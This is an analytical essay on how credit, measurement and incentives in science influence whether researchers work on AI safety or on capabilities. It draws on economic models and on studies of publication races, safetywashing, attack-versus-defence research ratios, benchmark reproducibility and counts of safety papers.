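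Changing topics is harder for real researchers than for those in the example. Kitcher mentions the difficulty of retraining, and Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues for this reason that the division of labour depends on institutions inside and outside science, partly through training, as well as on scientists' own choices. Someone who has spent five years learning to make models train faster would have to give up part of that advantage to study how models fail. Students who haven't yet specialised are the most likely to follow a change in credit.

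### Researchers who want more than credit

Stephan and Levin (1996) list three traditional incentives in science: love of the puzzle, interest in priority, and money. They report that the pleasure of research is generally considered too weak to motivate scientists without other rewards. A wish to do good isn't on their list, though it probably matters more in safety research than in most fields.

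Suppose a researcher can choose between a capabilities project that brings her 10 units of credit and society 10 units of value, and a safety project that brings her 4 units of credit and society 40 units of value. If she counts each unit of social value as w units of credit, the capabilities project is worth 10 + 10w to her and the safety project 4 + 40w. She chooses safety if w exceeds 0.2, meaning she would give up one unit of credit for slightly less than five units of social value.

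If peers gave the safety project 7 units of credit instead of 4, she would choose it once w exceeded 0.1. Her opinion of the research matters just as much. If she thinks the safety project will produce only 16 units of social value, perhaps because she doubts the method works, she won't choose it unless w exceeds 1. So a researcher can care a lot about society and still work on capabilities because she is sceptical of safety research or expects capable AI to do a lot of good.

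People who would work on safety for no credit don't necessarily increase the number of people working on it. Suppose that five of the 100 researchers are committed to safety and the rest care only about credit. If only those five worked on safety, they would earn 2 units of credit each, which would attract five credit-seekers from capabilities. Ten people would then work on safety, the same number as if nobody were committed. The committed researchers take places that others would have filled, much as a modest government subsidy only replaces what companies would have spent. The total rises only if more than ten people are committed, and each of them then earns less than 1 unit.

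In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern asked postdoctoral biologists about their job offers and compared several offers made to the same person. Employers that let their scientists publish offered lower pay. Comparing different people would have hidden this difference, because abler scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

The biologists in Stern's study may have accepted less money in order to publish because publications would help them get better jobs later, rather than because they loved science for its own sake. The result also concerns permission to publish, not the choice of topic. Still, it suggests that a pay gap between safety and capabilities researchers could reflect how much people like safety work as well as how little employers value it. If many people want to work on safety, employers can fill those jobs at lower salaries.

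### Do scientists follow the credit?

Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) provides some of the best evidence on this, though it comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists deposit these shapes in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, whose records show when two teams were working on the same protein at the same time. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each project was likely to earn, using only what a scientist could have known before starting, such as the protein's type and the number of earlier papers about it.

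They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of expected citations with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were four percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams, an increase of 60%. This fits the idea that scientists crowd into work that is likely to earn them credit. But studying a protein that matters for a common disease offers both credit and a chance to help patients, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two attracted the teams.

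Some of the archive's structures come from structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded consortia whose mission is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Only 19% of their structures led to a published paper, compared with 83% of everyone else's. The consortia worked on proteins with an average of 2.2 earlier papers, while other teams worked on proteins with 6.7. They were also less often in a race (3% of structures, compared with 8%). So scientists with less interest in publication did cover more neglected subjects. But the consortia's mission required them to cover neglected proteins, which weakens this as evidence about individual motives.

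*Race to the Bottom* is mainly concerned with how racing affects quality. Darwin had complained that naming a species after its first describer encouraged "hasty and careless work". In the archive, teams finished high-potential structures about two and a half months (11%) faster than low-potential ones. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which mostly reflects how well the proposed shape fits the experimental data.

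Adjusting for the size and complexity of the molecule, which could make high-potential proteins harder to work on, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. The gap also appeared among projects by the same senior scientist. The consortia, which had less to gain from coming first, took slightly longer over high-potential structures. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which researchers in several sciences said they would work faster and make fewer checks when told that a hypothetical project was very competitive.

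Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but repeating a typical structure costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion has been spent on improving rushed structures since 1971. More prestige for AI safety could cause the same problem. If ten groups were racing to publish the first test for hidden dangerous behaviour in a model, the winner might well skip some checks, and developers might rely on the test before anyone had repeated it.

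### The cost of coming second

The penalty for coming second seems to be milder than the usual winner-takes-all form of the priority rule implies. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which rival teams had independently deposited the same structure before either result was public. The archive keeps deposits secret until about the time of publication, so the losers had finished their work before they learned that they had lost.

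The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, so they still got 44% of the pair's total. Most of the difference came from the journals that accepted them. Among papers in the same journal, the losing ones had only 4% fewer citations. Losing hurt early-career scientists more, with their later work receiving 34% fewer citations, compared with 16% fewer for veterans.

Citations depended on reputation as well as timing. When a well-known laboratory published before an obscure one, it received 65% of the two papers' citations. An obscure laboratory that published before a well-known one received only 46%. This gives a student at a little-known university an extra reason to avoid topics that famous laboratories are working on.

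Scientists also overestimate both the penalty for being beaten to publication and the risk of it. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected a losing paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner. The biologists put the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication at 27%, while data from the archive suggest about 3%. Because people choose topics based on what they believe, the fear of coming second may push them away from crowded topics more strongly than the actual penalty would.

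### What carries over to AI

The pressure to publish first surely exists in AI, but the penalty for coming second may not be the same size as in research on protein structures. A protein has one right structure, so a second paper on it mostly confirms the first. Hill and Stein suspect that the penalty may be smaller in fields with more open-ended questions. In AI, two groups can raise a benchmark score by different methods that may both be useful, and two groups that look for flaws in the same chatbot will probably find different ones.

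AI researchers routinely post preprints, which are papers put online before peer review, whereas four-fifths of the structural biologists in the survey said that they rarely or never circulated their findings before journal publication. AI researchers are therefore likely to learn earlier that a rival has beaten them, when they can still change course. Structural biologists who lost at an earlier stage also changed course, taking 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost late, adding further structures and writing more about what the protein does. But preprints also let researchers claim priority without waiting for reviewers, which makes it easier to publish half-checked work.

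AI research also moves faster than structural biology. The less promising structures in Hill and Stein's data took about 1.8 years from data collection to deposit, and a language model can be obsolete sooner than that. A safety researcher who spends two years studying one model carefully may find that nobody uses it any more. If capabilities methods carry over to the next model more easily than findings about particular flaws do, fast publication favours capabilities. Safety methods that apply to any model wouldn't have this disadvantage.

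Industry pay probably makes the largest difference. In much of biology, credit leads to grants and academic posts, but in AI it can also lead to a job at a company that pays far more than a university. A paper on faster training and a paper on a safety test might earn the same number of citations, but if the first leads to more job offers from companies, it is more rewarding in a way that citation counts don't measure.

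Companies also keep many of their methods secret, and a researcher whose employer forbids publication earns money instead of credit. This secrecy could favour safety work. A company has less to lose from publishing a safety test than from publishing a training method that rivals will copy, so it may let safety teams publish more, though not findings that embarrass it. If AI researchers value publishing as much as Stern's biologists did, that freedom would help safety teams recruit.

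### Is it easier to stand out in a small field?

The claim that credit disfavours safety is weakest while the field is small, because a small field has many unanswered questions and few rivals trying to answer them. If only five people in the example worked on safety, each would earn twice as much credit as a capabilities researcher. A student who fears losing a race to a famous laboratory could do well to choose a topic that the laboratory ignores. If she writes the first good paper on a problem, everyone who later works on it may cite her.

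But a field can be too small for credit to attract people to it. Kitcher considers methods that need a critical mass, where the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose that each method in the example of the 100 chemists reaches its maximum chance once 30 people use it. If all 100 use crystallography, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to model building alone would have only a 0.1% chance, so nobody switches, although the community would do much better if 30 people did. If eight switched together, each would have a chance of nearly 0.7%, and others would want to join them. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director could start such a move by taking her students with her.

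The same could be true of a neglected safety problem. The first person to work on it has no one to build on her results, and reviewers may not see why it matters. In that case the field stays small, even if its members would be well rewarded if it grew.

Evidence from biomedicine also suggests that the advantage of new topics is limited. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans analysed millions of abstracts from Medline, a database of biomedical papers. They built a network of the chemicals mentioned in the abstracts and sorted papers by whether they introduced new chemicals and links or studied known ones further. They found that innovative papers were rarer and more likely to have a high impact, but concluded that the extra reward did not make up for the greater risk of failing to publish at all.

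In a hypothetical example, a low-risk project has a 90% chance of publication and would then earn 10 citations, for an expected 9. A risky project with a 50% chance of publication would have to earn more than 18 citations once published to beat it. The study's data contain only published papers, so the risk of failure is the hardest part to estimate. Foster and colleagues also looked at prizewinners and suggested that scientists who take such risks are making occasional gambles on extraordinary success. Their finding is relevant to safety research only when that research is new and risky. Applying an established safety test to another model is closer to traditional work, while radically improving a training method is closer to innovative work.

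Whether safety can gain credit without capabilities losing it depends on the kind of credit. A professorship that goes to a safety researcher can't also go to someone else. Citations are more flexible, because researchers create them as they write. Suppose each researcher gives out one unit of credit through the papers she cites. Capabilities researchers give 5% of their credit to safety work, while safety researchers give 45% to capabilities work because they have to cite the models and methods they study. With 90 people in capabilities and 10 in safety, 4.5 units flow in each direction and everyone receives 1. This is the same 90/10 split as before, but without a fixed amount of credit for either topic.

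If capabilities researchers started to use safety methods in their own work and gave safety work 10% of their citations, the number of people in safety would rise to about 18. The average capabilities researcher would lose credit at first, but once enough people had moved to safety, everyone would again earn 1 unit. A new prize that added 10 units of credit for safety to the original pools of 90 and 10 would also raise the number to about 18, and taking those 10 units from capabilities instead would raise it to 20.

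## How measurement decides which work earns credit

In the examples so far, the amount of credit peers award to each topic was a given. Peers have to judge work before they can credit it, and some work is much easier to judge. Anyone can read a benchmark score, but a reviewer may be unable to find out whether a safety method has ever prevented an accident.

### Two tasks that compete for the same effort

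*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the economics of this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they thought teachers paid by test scores would neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. They mention in a footnote a South Carolina teacher who gave her students answers to statewide tests to raise her own performance rating.

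In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks. The worker decides how much effort to put into each one. These efforts, written together as t, cost her C(t) and bring the employer a benefit B(t). The employer can't see the effort, only measurements that combine effort with chance. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a reward for each unit of measured performance, so chance affects the worker's pay as well, and most people dislike that. The best contract maximises

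B(t) − C(t) − ½ × r × V,

where V is the variance of her pay and r is how strongly she dislikes risk. The employer also has to allow for the fact that she will choose whatever effort suits her best under the contract. Doubling a reward quadruples the variance it adds, so strong rewards for a badly measured task are expensive.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show why it can be a mistake to reward measurable tasks strongly and others weakly. They concentrate on the case where an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on another. Suppose a researcher earns a₁ units of credit for each hour of benchmark work and a₂ for each hour of safety work. Moving an hour from safety to benchmarks is no more tiring and gains her a₁ − a₂. If a₁ is even slightly higher, she spends all her time on benchmarks. If peers can't measure the safety work at all, a₂ is zero, and she has no reason to do any unless a₁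 is zero too.

A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of one task. Suppose that h hours on either task produce a value of √h. If the employer rewards benchmark scores, the researcher works 50 hours a week, all on benchmarks, and produces √50, or about 7.1. With a fixed salary, she has no reason to favour either task. If she works 40 hours and splits them evenly, she produces 2 × √20, or about 8.9. With an even split, she produces more under the fixed salary as long as she works more than 25 hours a week, which seems very likely for someone who enjoys research.

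Real tasks don't usually compete this completely, since a change of task can be a rest. Suppose instead that the cost of effort is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k × t₁ × t₂, where k runs from 0 to 1 and says how far work on one task makes the other more tiring. At k = 1 only total effort matters. For lower values, the researcher's effort on safety is

t₂ = (a₂ − k × a₁) / (1 − k²),

or zero if that is negative. At k = 0 the reward for benchmark work has no effect on her safety work. At k = 0.5, with rewards of 1 for benchmarks and 0.6 for safety, she puts 0.13 units of effort into safety. If the benchmark reward rises to 1.2, she gives up safety work altogether, although nobody has cut the reward for it.

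Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it. They also recommend giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers, with strong rewards for those whose tasks are easy to measure. A company could do this by putting safety work in a separate team on flat salaries. Science as a whole can't, because it has no single employer. Thousands of reviewers and citing authors set the rewards, and none of them alone can make benchmark gains count for less.

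### Benchmark scores and accidents that never happen

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a serious accident, and a safety researcher halves that chance. The chance of ten years without an accident rises from 99.0% to 99.5%. Anyone who judges her work after ten years will almost certainly have seen no accident, but they would almost certainly have seen none without her work either. A colleague who raised a benchmark score by two points could show the result the same afternoon.

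Frequent failures are much easier to measure than rare ones. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a hundred, a tester can run 10,000 conversations before a repair and 10,000 after it. If the repair halves the failure rate, the count will fall from about 100 to about 50. So the multitask argument is strong for rare accidents and for dangers that only future systems will pose, but weak for everyday faults.

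Some older evidence of what machine-learning researchers count as an achievement comes from a study first released in 2021, in which Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers for the values behind them. Performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a thesis that includes the study, ranks building on past work second and novelty sixth. The novelty was mostly in methods or theoretical results. Very few papers were presented as new for applying an existing method in a new area or criticising earlier work, and a good deal of safety research does one or the other.

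*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* describes a feedback loop in which the emphasis on performance leads later research to emphasise it too. The study of the 100 papers can't establish that this happens, because all of them were highly cited. Without a comparison group of rarely cited papers, it's unclear whether discussing performance attracted the citations or whether nearly all machine-learning papers discuss it. The study also predates ChatGPT, so it is best read as history. Researchers do mention other aims. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), which builds on the study, found ten popular values in a sample of 100 abstracts, including fairness and ethics as well as implications for society.

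Researchers still complain about benchmarks. In *Position*, which argues that ideas should be at the centre of machine-learning research, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) describes a "complexity premium", in which reviewers treat large models and elaborate training as signs of depth. Rewards for the best reported score also favour groups with the most computing power. A simple experiment that isolates why something happens may look minor beside a record score, even if researchers learn more from it. Diaz-Rodriguez wants reviewers to ask what pattern an idea predicts in modern models and whether the experiment found it. Diaz-Rodriguez also criticises highly idealised theory and doesn't discuss safety in particular, but does defend the sort of work that would include a small experiment on why a model fails.

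It is a position paper, and it doesn't count how many such experiments reviewers turn down. It also gives too little weight to the way benchmarks let an unknown student who beats the record offer proof that doesn't depend on her reputation. If reviewers relied less on scores, they might rely more on judgement or on famous names.

### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

Reviewers respond to incentives too. Careful checking takes time, and few people outside the process learn who did it. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on Holmstrom and Milgrom with a model in which authors and reviewers each have two options. Authors can do "acceptance-oriented" research, planned around what reviewers are known to like, or exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers can check claims carefully or use "proxy assessment", relying on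 signs of merit that are easy to observe.

Some invented numbers show how the choices interact. Suppose an accepted paper is worth 10 to its author.

| | Cost of the work | Chance of acceptance with a careful review | Chance of acceptance with a proxy review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 4 | 50% | 20% |
| Acceptance-oriented | 2 | 20% | 40% |

If every review is careful, authors make an average net gain of 1 from exploratory research and nothing from acceptance-oriented research. If every review is a proxy review, they lose 2 from exploratory research and gain 2 from acceptance-oriented research. The two are equally attractive when a fifth of reviews are proxy reviews, and authors start to abandon exploration above that share.

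Acceptance-oriented papers take little effort to produce, so as they spread, reviewers have more to read and a stronger reason to check each one less carefully. Suppose reviewers switch to proxy assessment once half of all authors do acceptance-oriented work. The community then has two stable outcomes, one where everyone explores and reviewers check carefully, and one where authors write for the proxies and reviewers use them. In the second, an author who alone returns to exploration will have most of her papers rejected, and a reviewer who alone returns to careful checking just has more work. Small reforms may therefore fail, while a temporary push that moves enough people at once could have lasting effects.

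AI tools make the unwelcome outcome more plausible because they make papers easy to produce and can also review them. Liu and colleagues report that ICLR, a leading conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and collected 76,139 reviews. They also cite Luo and colleagues' audit of research produced by AI systems. Auditors who saw only the manuscripts detected problems with 53.7% accuracy, while those who also saw records of how the systems did the research reached 81.5%.

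The model uses illustrative numbers, and Liu and colleagues present it as a warning about a mechanism rather than a forecast for any conference. It also doesn't divide research into safety and capabilities. A study of a danger that no current AI system poses would probably count as exploratory, but a safety paper that tries a familiar attack on the latest chatbot and reports a success rate could be as acceptance-oriented as any capabilities paper.

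### What safety papers measure

Published safety research does lean heavily on scores. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. The classification follows a narrow definition of safety, which covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. It picked out 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 papers on AI ethics, meaning harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Their methods and evidence differ greatly:

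| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Silva mainly argues that safety research ignores racism against Black people, partly because of its methods. Of the 77 papers in the corpus that named Black or African-diaspora communities, 21% drew on participants, 19% on deployed systems and 14% on audits. None of the 77 was a safety paper, though Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the scheme assigns most work on social bias to ethics. But the choice of method can also cause researchers to miss other harms, since an automated test of a model can't show what happens to a patient who follows the model's advice.

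An abstract may omit a small human study, so the true shares could be somewhat higher. A bigger limitation is that Silva compares safety with ethics, not with capabilities research, where automated metrics may be just as common.

The 93.8% figure also has two possible explanations. Reviewers may favour safety papers with scores, while the rest are rejected or never written, as the multitask model would predict. Or a lot of safety research may be quite easy to measure, in which case measurement disadvantages it less than the argument assumes. Telling these explanations apart would take data on rejected submissions or abandoned projects, which a corpus of accepted papers doesn't include.

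### Safety scores that track capability

If scores earn the credit, what they measure matters. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. Their paper's title, *Safetywashing*, is their word for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The researchers combined the scores into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction in which the models differ most. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then ranked the same models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how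 closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order.

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, two capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average, and scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
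|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervision | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
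| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help to make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a larger model. On others, more capable models did worse. This is almost true by definition for WMDP, which gives lower scores to models that know more, but the result for sycophancy is less obvious.

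How a score is calculated can matter as much as what it is meant to measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, because the formula also penalises wrong answers. Across language models, the Brier score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

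Ren and colleagues suggest three sources of safetywashing. Work by safety teams or well-known safety researchers gets the safety label by default. Companies under public pressure like to report good safety numbers. Grant applicants describe capability work as safety work because funders want safety. Ren and colleagues don't count how often any of this happens. If it is common, it complicates the claim that safety goes unrewarded, because nobody would borrow the label unless it brought some benefit. Researchers whose safety work doesn't also make models more capable lose out, since they have to compete for the same money and attention.

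A property can correlate with capability and still matter for safety. A patient is safer with a chatbot that gives the right dose, even if it does so only because it is more capable. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that if truthfulness improves anyway as models improve, safety researchers should spend their time on problems that won't go away by themselves.

That advice is sound only if the improvement is large enough and comes early enough. A correlation between rankings can show which model is best, but not whether that model is good enough to give medical advice. If a research group solves a problem two years before larger models would have, it may also prevent a lot of harm in that time.

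Safety training could explain part of the correlation between benchmark scores and capability, but probably not most of it. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability itself had no effect. But the study also found correlations with capability of 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench among base models, which haven't yet gone through the later training that turns them into chatbots.

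The correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they can change. Ren and colleagues think some older robustness tests once measured something distinct and now mostly measure capability. They also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that gave random scores would have one too. They left out areas without established benchmarks, including research on making models transparent.

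### Does a method improve safety by more than capability?

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), two members of the safetywashing team, had earlier proposed a test for individual pieces of research. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, they ask researchers to measure how much a method advances a safety goal and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. They call the gain in capability a capabilities externality. They judge the method by the balance between the two, because more capable models can help or harm safety.

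Suppose a model scores 70 on capability and 60 on safety, and that among ordinary models each extra point of capability comes with an extra point of safety. One method raises the safety score to 66 and leaves capability unchanged. Another raises capability to 80 and safety to 70. A leaderboard of safety scores would rank the second method first, but an ordinary model with a capability score of 80 would also score 70 on safety. Only the first method makes the model safer than ordinary models of the same capability.

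Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the test to anomaly detection, which alerts an operator when a model meets something unfamiliar. More accurate image models are usually better at this too, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy. Training models on what users prefer does less well on the test, since users prefer smarter models.

Some researchers say they need more capable systems to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems can be worked on now, and that the rest of the field will supply the capability regardless. Others worry that safety research will make people feel safe and release models sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this as something to guard against, but their test wouldn't catch the problem because it measures what a method does to a model, not what a company does next. A better way of refusing dangerous requests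 could easily pass the test and still lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

The incentives that the test is meant to correct also discourage researchers from running it. The test takes extra experiments, and a researcher who finds that her method mainly raises capability has weakened her claim to have done safety research. She may therefore prefer not to run it unless reviewers insist.

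### Attacks and defences

Measurement affects the choice of work within safety research in another way. In AI security, an attack paper shows how to make a system fail or leak data, and a defence paper shows how to prevent this. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 overviews of the field. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

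The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depended strongly on where they appeared. At security conferences and journals it was 2.10 to 1, and it was at least 1.9 to 1 at each of the four major security conferences. In AI publications it was nearly even, at 1.12 to 1. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, four leading machine-learning conferences, all had more defence papers than attack papers. Computer vision conferences had far more attack papers, with ratios of 4.64 to 1 at CVPR and 17 to 1 at ECCV.

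Zhang's most persuasive explanation is that attack and defence papers face different standards. An attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model. Reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slower or less useful. A defence with a 97% chance of stopping any one attack has only a 54% chance of stopping 20 independent attacks. Every new model can also be the subject of a new attack paper. An attack keeps some of its prestige after the flaw is repaired, whereas a defence that someone later breaks looks like a mistake.

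Zhang also mentions cost. A university group can demonstrate a weakness in a laboratory, but protecting a real product may require new hardware or years of maintenance. Companies that do this work often keep it secret, so some of the imbalance may be in what gets published rather than what gets done.

If the doctoral student who looks for dangerous medical advice in a chatbot finds some, she has a striking result that reviewers can check. Whoever then has to make sure it never happens again is in a worse position. Measurement may therefore favour finding failures over preventing them, though both are safety research. But measurement can't be the whole explanation, since a defence is no easier to evaluate at ICML than at CVPR. The customs of each research community must matter too.

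Zhang finds it plausible that the balance is already right in new areas, because researchers have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang does not find this plausible for areas that researchers have studied for years, and notes that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022 as the field grew. Zhang also partly agrees that plenty of defences exist and the difficulty is getting companies to use them, and would count engineering and maintenance among the work that deserves more reward.

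These counts should be treated with caution because they cover only papers cited in overviews, not everything researchers published, and they depend heavily on which overviews are included. One overview, on a particular type of attack, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on mathematical guarantees of robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The overall ratio of attack to defence papers is 1.40 to 1, counting a paper once for each overview that cites it. It falls to 1.10 without the first of these overviews and rises to 1.92 without the second. The stronger evidence is that 11 of the 16 overviews cite more attacks than defences, and that a further set of surveys shows the same tendency, with an average ratio of 2.15 among the 15 for which Zhang could calculate one. Zhang also warns that the sample may not represent research on alignment or governance.

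### Which safety benchmarks catch on

Since benchmarks direct so much effort, the people who write the popular ones strongly influence the direction of safety research. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 31 safety benchmarks for language models from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The benchmarks cover jailbreaks, hallucination (invented facts) and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text a model will read. Two researchers tried to run the code for each benchmark on a powerful server, with up to four hours for setup and repairs.

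Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes, and only 16% had faultless installation instructions. Chu and colleagues then examined what correlated with adoption, using citations as a proxy. Benchmarks by prominent authors received more citations, as did benchmarks whose code ran straight away. Standard code quality scores had no detectable relationship with citations, and prominent authors did not write noticeably better code.

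Prominent authors may have better ideas about what to test, and tidy code is a poor guide to whether a benchmark measures anything important. The study covered 31 benchmarks, so it could also have missed modest effects. Still, the result fits the advantage well-known laboratories have in structural biology, and it suggests that a careful benchmark from an unknown group may attract few users.

Broken code affects safety as well as credit. Chu and colleagues describe benchmarks that stopped working after an update to OpenAI's software library, because their code didn't specify which version of the library to use. When a benchmark doesn't run, each group repairs it in its own way, so two groups may report different scores for the same model. A reader could mistake the difference for progress in safety.

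## How much safety research is published, cited and funded

In the available counts, safety papers receive more citations than the average AI paper, and most safety papers at leading conferences now come from people with no visible tie to a safety organisation. If AI researchers gave safety work less credit than other work, we would expect safety papers to be cited less and people with no particular commitment to safety to be slow to take it up. There are several ways to reconcile the claim with these counts, some of which fit the numbers better than others.

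### Two counts of safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, tracks research using a database of hundreds of millions of academic articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety came out between 2018 and 2023. Output grew by 312% over the period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research.

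For these figures, ETO defines safety research broadly, as research that aims to make AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". That includes keeping AI systems under control, but also reducing bias, explaining a model's decisions, coping with noisy data and training users. It excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency and most research on privacy.

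ETO's newer tables cover 2019 to 2024 and give figures by country. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO puts at 21% of the total, so there must have been about 56,000. The same calculation for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share is about 3%.

The increase from 2% to 3% may not be real, because changes in ETO's data make its editions hard to compare. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, found that American authors contributed to 40% of safety articles. The figure was 30% in the next edition and 21% in the newest. Successive editions share five of their six years, so the true share can't have fallen that fast. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions that ETO has improved its data on authors' affiliations.

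The classifier adds its own errors. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to label enough others to train a model. ETO kept a rule if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were about safety. Safety articles are so rare that even a small error rate could distort the count. If the trained model wrongly labelled 1% of all other AI articles as safety, it would add about 18,000 articles, or a third of the 56,000. ETO also considered the year of publication as a clue to whether an article was about safety, which could have added some artificial growth to the count.

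The second count, from a conference tracker, is narrower and more recent. It covers three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The tracker uses a language model to sort every accepted paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four groups: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
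|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 8.3% and ETO's 3% describe different years, so they don't necessarily conflict. From 2019 to 2024, the period covered by ETO's newer tables, the tracker counted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%. That is lower than ETO's figure, as expected from a narrower definition, although the two also cover different publications. Silva's narrow count of ten conferences gives 3.1% for 2020 to 2025, and the tracker gives 3.2% for the same years. Both used language models to identify safety papers from their abstracts, so they may share some mistakes, but their agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular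 prompt.

The missing NeurIPS papers probably make little difference to the 2026 share, because the three conferences have had similar shares so far. A bigger limitation is that the tracker doesn't cover workshops, preprints, company reports or blog posts, where much safety research appears. Part of the growth could therefore be work that people would once have put on a blog and now submit to a conference. That would still mean that safety researchers had started to compete for ordinary academic credit and were getting some.

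### What the safety papers are about

The tracker also sorts its 2,328 safety papers by topic:

| Topic | What it involves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what goes on inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstanding inputs designed to cause mistakes | 298 | 13% |
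| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its flaws | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Blocking harmful requests and outputs | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could, say, help with a cyberattack | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | Watching models in use for signs of trouble | 53 | 2% |
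| Nine other topics | | 159 | 7% |

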